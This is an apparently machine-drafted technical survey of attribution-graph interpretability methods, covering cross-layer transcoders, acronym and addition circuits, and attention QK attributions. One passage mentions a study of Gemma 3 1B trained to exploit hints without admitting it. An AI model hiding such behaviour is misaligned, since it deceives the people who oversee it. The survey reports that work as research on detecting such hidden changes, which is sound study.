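Here a_s is the source's strength, d_s,ℓ is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the vector the target reads. The matrix P_ℓ carries a vector from the source's position at layer ℓ to the target's position and layer. It is a Jacobian like the one in the Jacobian lens, but for a single prompt and with the MLPs, attention weights and denominators held constant. A feature's input, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges.

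P_ℓ can be written out as a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either stays at its position through the skip connection, which multiplies the vector by 1, or passes through one attention head, which multiplies it by the attention weight and the head's matrix W_O W_V. The matrix for a path is the product of its steps. A path through two heads therefore contains OV₂OV₁, the virtual attention head of Elhage and colleagues, multiplied by both attention weights. (The frozen denominators also scale each path.)

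Suppose a source feature has a strength of 3 and only two paths lead to the target, each through one head:

| Path | Source strength | Attention weight | eᵀ · OV · d | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head one | 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Head two | 3 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Edge | | | | 0.3 |

The graph shows only the total edge weight of 0.3, which a single weak head could also produce. It doesn't show that head two cancels half of what head one delivers, or that switching off head two would double the weight to 0.6.

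The single-head formula of Dunefsky and colleagues separates such contributions. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to find which earlier tokens activated a feature and through which heads. It then describes the feature from those tokens instead of from whole passages.

### How tracing handles changing directions

The edge formula accounts for the change of direction between positions because it includes each head's OV matrix. In the four-dimensional example from the beginning, a source feature that writes 2e₁ and a target feature that reads along e₃ have an edge of 2 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, even though their vectors are perpendicular.

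The CLT's separate decoders handle changes of direction at a single position. One feature can write 2e₁ at its own layer and add 2e₃ at a later one, as in the earlier example of a direction that changes through added content. If the later decoder writes −2e₁ + 2e₃ instead, it removes the old copy, and the concept moves from e₁ to e₃. In both cases, an ordinary transcoder would need a second feature at the later layer.

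Ameisen and colleagues found that some CLT features write mainly to one layer or a few, others write strongly through to the last layer, and most fall in between. Long decoder vectors at many layers need not mean that a feature is equally meaningful at all of them. *fmxcoders* reports a similar mismatch in crosscoders, which are related dictionaries trained jointly across layers. Their decoder lengths were spread evenly over the layers, yet only one or two layers effectively drove each feature's activation. A CLT feature reads from a single layer by design, so this problem can't occur in the same form.

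#### Could all features share one map?

Ameisen and colleagues suggest that separate decoders, which take a lot of compute, may be largely unnecessary. Linear maps between layers, shared by all features, might provide most of the benefit, with one matrix per step carrying every feature's direction forward. Oskin found that a fixed linear map predicts three quarters of what a layer adds, which makes this plausible, but such a map could be a shear or a stretch as easily as a rotation.

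Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations tested versions of this idea on GPT-2. In a skip transcoder, what an earlier feature wrote passes through the linear paths of later layers, so the feature has "effective decoders" in those layers without needing its own parameters there. Skip transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs more accurately than ordinary transcoders, but their attribution graphs were no better.

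The measure for the graphs was the replacement score, the share of influence on the model's answer that traces back to the input tokens instead of ending in error terms. Lindsey and colleagues suspect the skip paths pass on errors from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, the skip paths helped somewhat, but CLTs still did better.

They also tried an "incremental" CLT, in which each feature has one encoder and one decoder per layer, and its strength at a layer is the sum of its encoders' contributions up to that layer. It scored about as well as ordinary transcoders of the same size and, with a skip path added, about as well as a full CLT of the same size.

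A shared linear map alone therefore doesn't replace separate decoders, but it may come close when combined with shared features. Lindsey and colleagues were still investigating that result, and they list why cross-layer connections help as an open question.

### From "Digital" to "DAG"

In the acronym graph, three features are active on the word "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its initial D matters here, and all three have positive edges to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues group such features by hand into "supernodes".

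At the last position, a group of six features labeled "say D_" promotes answers that start with D (the underscore stands for the other letters). The edges from "Digital" to this group run through attention heads. The heads' OV circuits write into a subspace of the residual stream at the last position, and the MLPs there amplify the signal in that subspace. An input feature becomes an output feature in two stages. A head first changes its direction and position, and an MLP then turns the result into a strong push toward particular tokens.

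"Analytics" and "Group" have similar paths. "Analytics" activates a "say _A" feature, and the signals for D and A both feed a "say DA_" group. These groups feed the "say DAG" features, which raise the logit of "DAG". For "Analytics", the intermediate groups are in layer 13 and above.

Each of the three words reaches the answer through intermediate features and also through direct edges. The direct edges represent paths that run through attention heads but no further MLP features. The heads on these paths resemble the name movers in GPT-2 small.

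Other features detect that the text is in an acronym and that the acronym already begins with N, and these also raise the logit of "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suppose that it mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph would not show because the attention weights are frozen.

The feature labels are approximate. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A true "say during" feature would be active on all twelve, but each feature they found was active on only some of them, and larger CLTs had narrower features. The six features in "say D_" may likewise differ in ways that don't matter for this prompt.

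### Cutting the graph down

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, most of them unimportant. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total of all edges into the same target. If a feature has incoming edges of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, their shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With these shares in a matrix M, the total influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

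B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I.

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If the source with the share of 0.6 feeds a feature that supplies half of the answer's input, the source's influence on the answer along that path is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the answer, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one node in ten and about one edge in 500.

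Pruning removes some of the explanation. For a similar prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", the default threshold left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. This score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than error terms. A looser threshold left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87.

With absolute values, a strong negative edge counts as important. Heads can still cancel each other within an edge, because their contributions are summed before the absolute value is taken. If head two in the earlier example had contributed −0.6, the edge would be zero, and pruning would discard a connection that two heads carry strongly.

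### Testing the path by steering

The graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues test the graph's predictions by changing features in the original model. Adding a feature's decoder vector at each layer as the model runs could count part of the feature's effect twice. For example, the model may compute its MLP output at layer 3 from what it wrote at layer 2, so the vector added at layer 2 may already change the output at layer 3.

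They use "constrained patching" instead. They choose a range of layers, calculate the MLP outputs there with the altered feature, and fix the outputs at those values. After that range, the model's own MLPs run freely. Attention weights stay at their original values throughout, so the test, like the graph, misses any effect the feature has by changing them.

The researchers suppressed each supernode in the acronym graph by setting its features to the opposite of their original values. Suppressing a word's features weakened the related letter features, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". Suppressing "say _A" hardly changed the answer. This supernode contains just one feature, and much of its influence passes through "say DA_". Setting that feature to minus five times its original value did have an effect.

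Varying the last patched layer provides another test. "Analytics" works mainly through features in layers 13 and above, so a patch that also fixes those layers should have less effect, because they can no longer respond. Ameisen and colleagues ran this test and give the same explanation for the decline in the effect.

These tests are weaker than they look because the direct edges are almost certain to pass. An edge from "Digital" to "say D_" is a product of fixed vectors, matrices and attention weights, and the intervention uses the same ones. The real test is the later effects, such as the loss of "DAG". The tests are also weaker because Ameisen and colleagues report each supernode at the patching range that suppressed the answer most.

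They reverse features because setting them to zero often has too little effect to change the output. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism, and that the rest keeps working when they switch the features off.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn and measured how much each later feature changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence the graph assigns to each pair of features was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. A feature's total influence on the answer also predicted the effect of removing it better than its strength or its direct edge to the answer did.

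A stricter test is to make the same small change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compare how their vectors respond. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences compounded with each layer. The direction of the response gradually became less accurate, but its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries.

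Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization causes the errors in size. In the original model, a change that lengthens the vector also raises the denominator, which dampens the effect. The local replacement model lacks this dampening because its denominator is fixed.

A graph is therefore more reliable about a feature's effects in the next few layers than about a long chain of effects, which is a reason to prefer the short paths that CLTs produce. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path length from the input to the answer was 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. One path from the ordinary transcoders contained seven features that all represented Copenhagen, which the CLT merged into features at layer 1.

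Shorter paths also have fewer points where a missing feature can break them. On a prompt whose answer is "telephone", the replacement score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders, although their completeness scores were nearly equal (0.80 and 0.78). Ordinary transcoders accounted for almost as much of each step as the CLT did, but much less of the whole path from input to answer.

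The method fails on some prompts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, so they miss cases in which the model gives an answer because a competing feature was suppressed.

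### Does the replacement follow the model's own steps?

A CLT could reproduce every MLP output perfectly and still compute it differently from the model. The Copenhagen graph may be an example. With ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows a shorter path without this reinforcement. If the model does reinforce the concepts this way, the CLT graph is easier to read but misrepresents the computation.

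The design of CLTs encourages this kind of shortcut. Suppose one MLP reads A and writes B, and a later MLP reads B and writes C. A faithful CLT would use one feature for each step. But a single feature could read A, write B at the earlier layer and write C at the later one. As long as B only comes from A, both versions reconstruct the outputs equally well.

The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut. With strengths and decoder lengths of 1 and c = 1, the penalty is 2 tanh(1) ≈ 1.52 for the two-feature version and tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89 for the single feature, whose joined decoder has length √2. But if someone removes B between the two layers, the real model no longer produces C, while the shortcut still predicts it.

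*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model that computes Boolean functions by known steps. The CLT represented multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits, which matched the behavior but hid the actual computation. A LessWrong post on the same study adds that common sparsity penalties can encourage this. It also gives preliminary evidence that, in real language models, ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behavior. The study was a one-week project, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

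Ordinary transcoders can't take this shortcut, because their features write only to their own layer, but they aren't guaranteed to be faithful either. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, demonstrates this with a one-layer model that computes absolute values. Two neurons are enough to compute |x|, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the post constructs cases in which a transcoder uses a different mechanism.

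The interventions changed the original model's answer, which supports the claim that "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" contribute to "DAG" along separate paths. The number and order of the steps in between are less certain. The model may strengthen or combine the letters gradually over several layers, while the CLT represents this process with one feature. Checking this would require removing an intermediate result between two layers and comparing the model's response with the CLT's prediction.

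### The method on open models

Ameisen and colleagues worked with two Anthropic models that outsiders can't inspect, so independent tests depend on open models and tools. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a library that computes attribution graphs for open models with up to 14 billion parameters. It calculates all the edges into a target exactly with one backward pass, whereas some earlier methods removed features one at a time and had to run the model for each.

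They reproduced in Gemma 2 2B a result found earlier in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the graph contained features for Texas, which the prompt never mentions. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and raised features for California to ten times their original strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.44 to 0.09, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 0.30. Interventions this large show that the features can control the answer, but not that the graph's edge weights are right.

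Lindsey and colleagues describe further replications. In Gemma 2 2B, they found direct shortcuts from Dallas to Austin alongside the path through Texas. Researchers at Goodfire wrote their own implementation and applied it to GPT-2 on the task of continuing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some of the features they found worked only for a narrow range of starting years, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. These results differ from those of an earlier study of the same behavior. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrow features probably result from how sparse transcoders represent a computation.

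Training still takes the most compute. A CLT has about half as many decoder vectors per feature as the model has layers, and Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on an H100, a data-center graphics processor. They estimate 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with 5 million features and more training text.

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) provide open software for the whole process, from training to the finished graph. They trained a CLT with about one million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression reduced the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 across GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, in line with other implementations.

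Researchers can also use pretrained CLTs, such as those in Gemma Scope 2. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar apply these to a version of Gemma 3 1B that they had trained to exploit hints without admitting it. They use CLTs trained on the unmodified model to detect what the extra training changed. Draye and colleagues still freeze the attention weights when they compute their graphs, and name attention as an important next step.

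## Adding 36 and 59: combining what attention has delivered

In the acronym, a head could turn "Digital" into a push toward "D" without using the other words. In addition, neither 36 nor 59 alone determines the last digit of the answer, so the model has to bring information about both numbers to one position and combine it there.

Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answers all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they plotted the strength of every feature active at "=" for each pair. A feature that depends on the sum appears as a diagonal line, and one that depends on both last digits appears as a grid of points. The plot describes the feature completely on these prompts. When they had only ordinary text examples, they mistakenly thought that a "6 plus 9" feature detected any sum ending in 5.

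### Separate paths for the last digit and the size

Features at the tokens "36" and "59" represent each number's last digit, its exact value and its rough size. Attention carries this information to "=", where the model computes the answer in steps:

1. Lookup features respond to combinations of the two numbers. The feature "_6 + _9" is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and other lookup features respond to pairs of rough sizes.
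2. Sum features represent properties of the result. The last-digit path activates "sum = _5", and the magnitude paths activate "sum ~92".
3. Together, these activate "sum = _95", which raises the logit of "95".

Neither kind of path is enough to determine the sum alone. A last digit of 5 also fits 85, and a size of about 92 also fits 93, but 95 is the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

### Why the model needs a lookup step

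A feature that detects a sum can't get its input directly from what attention delivers. Suppose the attention weights and normalization stay the same whichever numbers appear, and the vector at each number's position depends only on that number. The heads then add one vector for the first number x and another for the second number y. A feature at "=" that reads this total has the input

f(x, y) = p(x) + q(y) + c,

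where p and q are the two numbers' contributions and c is everything else. It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = p(1) + p(2) + q(3) + q(4) + 2c = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both inputs on the left exceed its threshold θ, so their total exceeds 2θ. At least one input on the right must also exceed θ. The feature is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't be a general detector for "sum = 5". Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

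A lookup feature can satisfy the constraint. Let p(x) be 1 if the first number ends in 6 and q(y) be 1 if the second ends in 9, with both 0 otherwise. With c = 0 and a threshold of 1.5, the feature is active only when both conditions hold. A later feature can then detect sums ending in 5 by adding the outputs of the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on. This works because the thresholds make those outputs nonadditive in the two numbers.

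The constraint also applies to the order of the numbers. A single feature that responded to both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 would also have to respond to 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. Under these assumptions, the model needs separate lookup features for the two orders.

A real model could violate the proof's assumptions. The position of "59" can attend to "36", so an MLP there could combine the numbers before anything reaches "=", and a head's attention weights could depend on the numbers. The proof therefore shows that a nonlinear step must come before the sum feature, but not that this step must happen at "=".

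### Suppressing a digit

To test the paths, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the opposite of their original values, as they had for the acronym. Suppressing "_6" weakened the lookup feature "_6 + _9" and the later features "sum = _5" and "sum = _95", but left "sum ~92" mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the magnitude path but did not affect the last-digit path. These results are good evidence that the paths are separate because they include indirect effects on the sum features, whereas direct edges are almost certain to pass such a test.

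With "_6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98. With "_9" suppressed instead, it answered 91. A simple explanation fits the first answer but not the second. If the magnitude path still supplied the nineties and the remaining last digit was added to itself, suppressing "_6" would give 9 + 9 = 18 and an answer of 98, but suppressing "_9" would give 6 + 6 = 12 and an answer of 92.

The graph doesn't imply that the remaining digit should replace the missing one. Reversing a feature also differs from removing it, and may produce a combination of activations that no real pair of digits would. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the 98. The two answers do support the narrower claim that suppressing a last digit changes the last digit of the result but not the tens digit.

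Suppressing the "_6 + _9" lookup features spread the model's answers over a range of five, and suppressing "sum = _95" spread them over a wider range. Both results are roughly as expected if the magnitude paths still supplied an approximate answer.

### Which connections hold for every prompt?

An attribution graph describes how the model computes one sum. To find out how the model adds in general, researchers need connection strengths that don't depend on the prompt. Whether these exist depends on the path from one feature to another.

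A feature can write to the residual stream at its own position, where a later feature reads it directly. Attention heads can also carry its output to a later feature, or it can influence one indirectly by activating features in between. Attention must carry the output of the "_6" feature from the token "36" to "=". The lookup features at "=" can then influence the sum features directly through the residual stream.

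For the direct route, Ameisen and colleagues define a virtual weight,

V_st = (Σ d_s,ℓ) · e_t, summed over layers ℓ from the source's layer up to the one before the target's.

Here d_s,ℓ and e_t are the writing and reading vectors from the edge formula. Ignoring normalization, the source adds its strength times the virtual weight V_st to the target's input on every prompt. For example, with a strength of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5, it always adds 2.

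The attention route has no such constant, because each head's attention weight scales its contribution and changes with the prompt. In the earlier example of an edge that two heads carry, the total was 0.3, but it would be −0.51 if another prompt swapped the two attention weights. The same pair of features can therefore have a positive connection on one prompt and a negative one on another. Listing the fixed part for every head (eᵀ · OV · d in that example) would not show where each head attends, and would miss paths that pass through several heads.

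Virtual weights can therefore show how the model computes with the numbers at "=", but not how the numbers got there.

#### Interference

Many large virtual weights have no function. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain why in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note whose results they ask readers to treat with low confidence. Suppose 100 features pass through a stream with 20 dimensions, and each should affect only itself. The ideal weights then form a 100 × 100 identity matrix, which has rank 100. The real weights pass through 20 dimensions, so their rank is at most 20. Unless the model drops most of the features, some unrelated features must have nonzero weights between them.

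These interference weights do no harm if the two features are never active together, but they make the virtual weights hard to interpret. In the 18-layer model, many of the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

Ameisen and colleagues correct for this with statistics on which features are active together. For a source i and a target j with strengths a_i and a_j, the corrected weight is

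V_ij · E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j],

where E is the average over a large sample of text. If the two features are never active together, the result is zero. The correction made the connections of the game feature much easier to interpret.

However, the statistics can outweigh the connection itself, so some extremely small virtual weights get high scores. The method also handles inhibition badly. A weight of −5 that always keeps its target switched off would get a score of zero, even though it does exactly what a strong inhibitory connection should do.

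For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could avoid the correction by keeping only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining virtual weights made sense. Features for sums ending in 5, for example, received input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. The steps found for 36 + 59 therefore seem to be part of a more general circuit.

Interference also occurs in trained language models. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which expands to about 331 million virtual weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. But nearly half of the weights in a random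 sample reduced the loss on average, so removing interference still leaves far too many weights to examine one by one. They suspect that a different set of basic units would help more than a better way to filter out interference.

### Many heuristics or a clock?

Two earlier accounts of addition describe the combining step differently. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models use a "bag of heuristics". They studied four open models, including Llama 3 8B, on the four basic arithmetic operations. In Llama, a few attention heads each copied information from a single number or operator to the last position, and the MLPs there produced the answer. A simple classifier could read the answer accurately at that position only from layer 16 onward, which also suggests that attention delivers the numbers before the model combines them.

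About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do the MLPs' part of the computation. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules, such as "the result lies between 150 and 180" or "the first number is even". Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on sums that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points from a baseline of 95%, and had less effect on other sums. Accuracy didn't fall further because several rules support each answer.

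The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku include many of the same heuristics, but they build on one another. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "graph of heuristics", in which lookup features feed sum features, and rough sums feed more precise ones.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, start from how models represent numbers. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they describe a number a by one linear coordinate and, for each period T of 2, 5, 10 and 100, a point on a circle:

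(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)).

They call the whole shape a helix. On the circle with period 10, 36 lies at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees. That is the angle for a last digit of 5. On the circle with period 100, adding the angles the same way gives 95.

For a fixed second number, this "Clock" algorithm would be a true rotation of the first number's circle. But the angle depends on the second number, so no fixed matrix can perform it for all sums. The formula

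cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

contains products of the two numbers' coordinates, whereas fixed attention can only add the numbers' contributions. The Clock algorithm therefore needs a nonlinear step just as the lookup account does.

In GPT-J, 11 of the 20 most important heads mainly carry the helices of the two numbers to the last position. MLPs 14–18 then build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by running a sum with the wrong first number and replacing the vector at that number with the helix fitted to the right one. This raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the right number's actual vector, so the helix captures most of what GPT-J uses for addition. On three other tasks, including integer division, the helix did worse than a general-purpose description with the same number of dimensions.

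The evidence for the combining step is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the trigonometric products in the model, and the helix for the sum had less causal effect in Llama than in the other two models.

The two accounts overlap considerably. A neuron that reads a wave with period 10 and is active only near the wave's peak also acts as a heuristic for a single last digit. But some important features in Claude 3.5 Haiku promote numbers that start with 9 or 95, and these waves don't describe such features well. The cross-layer transcoder can't show which description is more basic, because it has to express the computation in sparse features even if the model uses smooth circles.

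Later work supports the periodic representation more than it supports any particular account of how the model combines the numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trained probes for periodic components on addition in Llama, then used them to steer the model's answers on tasks about cyclic concepts that were not in the probes' training data. This is strong causal evidence, because a probe that had only learned a correlation in the addition prompts would be unlikely to transfer. The study also found a sparse set of addition neurons that group by period, which fits both accounts.

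The evidence is cleaner in small models trained only on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) found that five periodic components of the MLP activations at "=" were enough to preserve the solution, and that the models needed them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how two-layer networks combine such components by a kind of majority vote among neurons. A language model could use a similar vote, but results from networks trained only on arithmetic don't show that it does.

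Both accounts also come from models that represent each of these numbers as a single token. A model that splits 36 into "3" and "6" would need extra steps to combine the digits, and might add differently.

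## Multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions: why heads attend where they do

In the addition prompts, it was fairly clear that the model had to attend to both numbers from "=", and the hard part was combining them. In a multiple-choice question, attending to the right option is most of the task. One prompt asks Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B", and its attribution graph traces the answer to "B" features on the token "B". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this explanation isn't helpful, because the graph doesn't show why the model attended to option B rather than the others.

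The graph for "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" has the same problem. It contains a strong direct edge from "Sally" features to the logit of "Sally", so it shows that the model copied the name but not how the heads found it.

The cause is the frozen attention weights, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes the same limit in its own graphs.

Kamath and colleagues add two calculations to the graphs. QK attributions break a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, and head loadings divide each edge among the heads that carry it.

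### The score as a sum over pairs of features

Before the softmax, and leaving out the division by the square root of the head's width, a head's score for the positions t and s is

score(t,s) = x_tᵀ W_QK x_s, with W_QK = W_QᵀW_K.

This is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each of the two vectors if the other stays fixed. A sparse autoencoder rewrites both vectors as sums of features:

x_t = Σ a_i v_i + b + r_t, and x_s = Σ a_j v_j + b + r_s.

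Here a is a feature's strength, v is its decoder vector, b is a constant bias, and r is the error, the part of the vector that the autoencoder misses. Multiplying out gives one term for every pair of a query-side and a key-side component. A pair of features contributes

a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j),

and the remaining terms involve a bias or an error. All of them together add up exactly to the score. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the same expansion and separates the part in brackets, which depends only on the model's weights, from the strengths, which change with the text.

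Suppose two features are active at the query position, with strengths of 2 and 1, and two at the key position, with strengths of 1.5 and 1. The head matches the first query feature with the first key feature and the second with the second, and the weights for the other two pairs are small. The bias and error terms are zero.

| Query feature | Key feature | Product of strengths | Weight | Contribution |
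|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 2 × 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | Second | 1 × 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First | Second | 2 × 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Second | First | 1 × 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Score | | | | 3.85 |

The first pair contributes 78% of the score. Removing the first key feature would lower the score by 3.15, because that feature also appears in one of the cross terms.

With 100 active features on each side, one head would have 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions, so Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and start with the largest. These terms come with feature labels, whereas Franco and Crovella's decomposition had far fewer terms but someone still had to work out what each direction meant. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) take an intermediate approach in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They split the space that queries and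 keys share into a few low-rank components that people can interpret, and attention scores are high when a query and a key align within one of these components.

Only one of the two kinds of bias term affects where the head attends. A query feature paired with the key-side bias adds the same amount to the attention score at every source position (leaving normalization aside), so it has no effect. The query-side bias paired with a key feature draws the head toward that feature whatever the current position holds, and terms of this kind appear in several of the cases below.

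#### Competition and distance

The softmax turns a head's scores into attention weights, so the weight on one position also depends on the scores of the others. If a head can attend to two positions with scores of 3.85 and 2.85, the first gets a weight of 0.73. If the second score then rises to 4.85, the first position's weight drops to 0.27, even though every feature pair contributes the same amount to its score as before. Explaining why a head attended to one position may therefore require explaining why it ignored another. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions for all positions, including negative attributions, but have to look for the important negative ones by hand.

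The same group had not solved this by May 2026, when *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presented an interactive tool for studying heads. A head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score than B. Luger and colleagues looked at one pair of positions at a time, so they could not have seen such a rule.

Many models also use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. This rotation happens inside the head and doesn't change the residual stream. It makes the weight of a feature pair depend on the distance between the two tokens. Suppose a query and a key point the same way in a plane that turns by 30° per token. A pair that contributes 3 at distance zero then contributes 3 cos 90° = 0 at a distance of three tokens. Kamath and colleagues describe their method for ordinary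 attention without this step, but they expect it to extend to all the common variants that they know of.

### Which heads carried the edge

Knowing why a head attended somewhere is only useful if the head matters for the answer. An edge between two autoencoder features in neighbouring layers is a sum of three parts, which run through attention, through the MLP and through the skip connection. Head h contributes

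a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) · A_h(t,s)

to the attention part, where W_O and W_V are that head's matrices and A_h(t,s) is its attention weight. This is the head loading. The formula resembles the single-head formula for transcoders, but it uses the target's decoder vector where that one used the encoder vector, and it also multiplies by the target's strength. In the earlier example of an edge of 0.3, the two head loadings would be 0.6 and −0.3 (for a target strength of 1), so the cancellation that the total hides becomes visible.

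The calculation needs features at every layer. A transcoder edge can span many layers, and the number of paths multiplies at each one. With 12 heads and the skip connection, there are 13 choices per layer, so an edge that spans ten layers has 13¹⁰ (about 138 billion) possible paths, not counting the choice of token positions. Cross-layer transcoders don't help, because their features are separated by just as many attention layers.

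If there are features at each layer, every edge crosses one layer only, and 12 loadings describe its attention part completely. Kamath and colleagues call this "checkpointing". They tried three versions:

- multi-token transcoders, which imitate attention layers much as transcoders imitate MLPs
- autoencoders on each attention layer's output, used alongside transcoders for the MLPs
- autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer

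They settled on the residual stream because reconstruction errors in the other two versions built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

The drawback is that edges now pass through the model's own MLPs, which are not linear. Kamath and colleagues use gradients there, and a gradient describes only small changes around the current state. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1.5) and x and y both equal 1, its output is 0.5. The gradient-based contribution of x is 1, but removing x lowers the output by only 0.5, because the output can't go below zero. The new graphs therefore explain attention better than the transcoder graphs but MLPs less clearly, and an attribution may hold for only one prompt.

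### Aunt Sally

In the two-layer induction circuit, a previous-token head records at each token which token came before it, and an induction head uses that information to determine where to attend. Kamath and colleagues found both steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with features in place of exact tokens.

In the first step, heads at the first "Sally" attend to the "Aunt" before it. Their OV circuits turn an "Aunt" feature into a "last token was Aunt" feature. The dominant feature pair in their QK circuits is "first name" on the query side and "title preceding a name" on the key side. The key-side feature is active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr." These heads therefore respond to the words themselves, unlike a head that always attends one token back. Position presumably matters too, since a text can contain several titles and "Sally" should attend to the nearest, but Kamath and colleagues left position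 out of the analysis.

In the second step, heads at the second "Aunt" attend to "Sally", and their OV circuits turn "Sally" into "say Sally". Their QK circuits seem to combine a preference for any name with a more specific match for the names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues picked the heads with the highest loadings and scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the input to those heads' QK circuits. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. Because the OV circuits still received the unaltered "Sally", a change in attention must have caused the model to lose the name. The test is therefore more specific than suppressing a feature throughout the model.

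The intervention needed 3 to 10% of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start doing so, much as other heads in GPT-2 small took over when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention of all the other heads, the intervention needed fewer than half as many, which supports this explanation. They have not studied the compensation in detail.

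Besides compensation, a behavior may involve many heads because training spread the computation more widely than necessary. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that five heads in a model with sparse attention did the work of more than forty in the ordinary version. This method would have more difficulty with a behavior that emerges only from several heads together and can't be read in any one of them. Luger and colleagues suspect that such behaviors exist but know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

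#### Several matches in one head

If a prompt gives an aunt's name as "Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", the model completes it with "Sue". Two feature matches contribute to the attention score. A "Mary" feature on the query side interacts with a "token after Mary" feature on the key side, and a "name of aunt/uncle" feature on one side interacts with its counterpart on the other. Features from different pairs interact only weakly.

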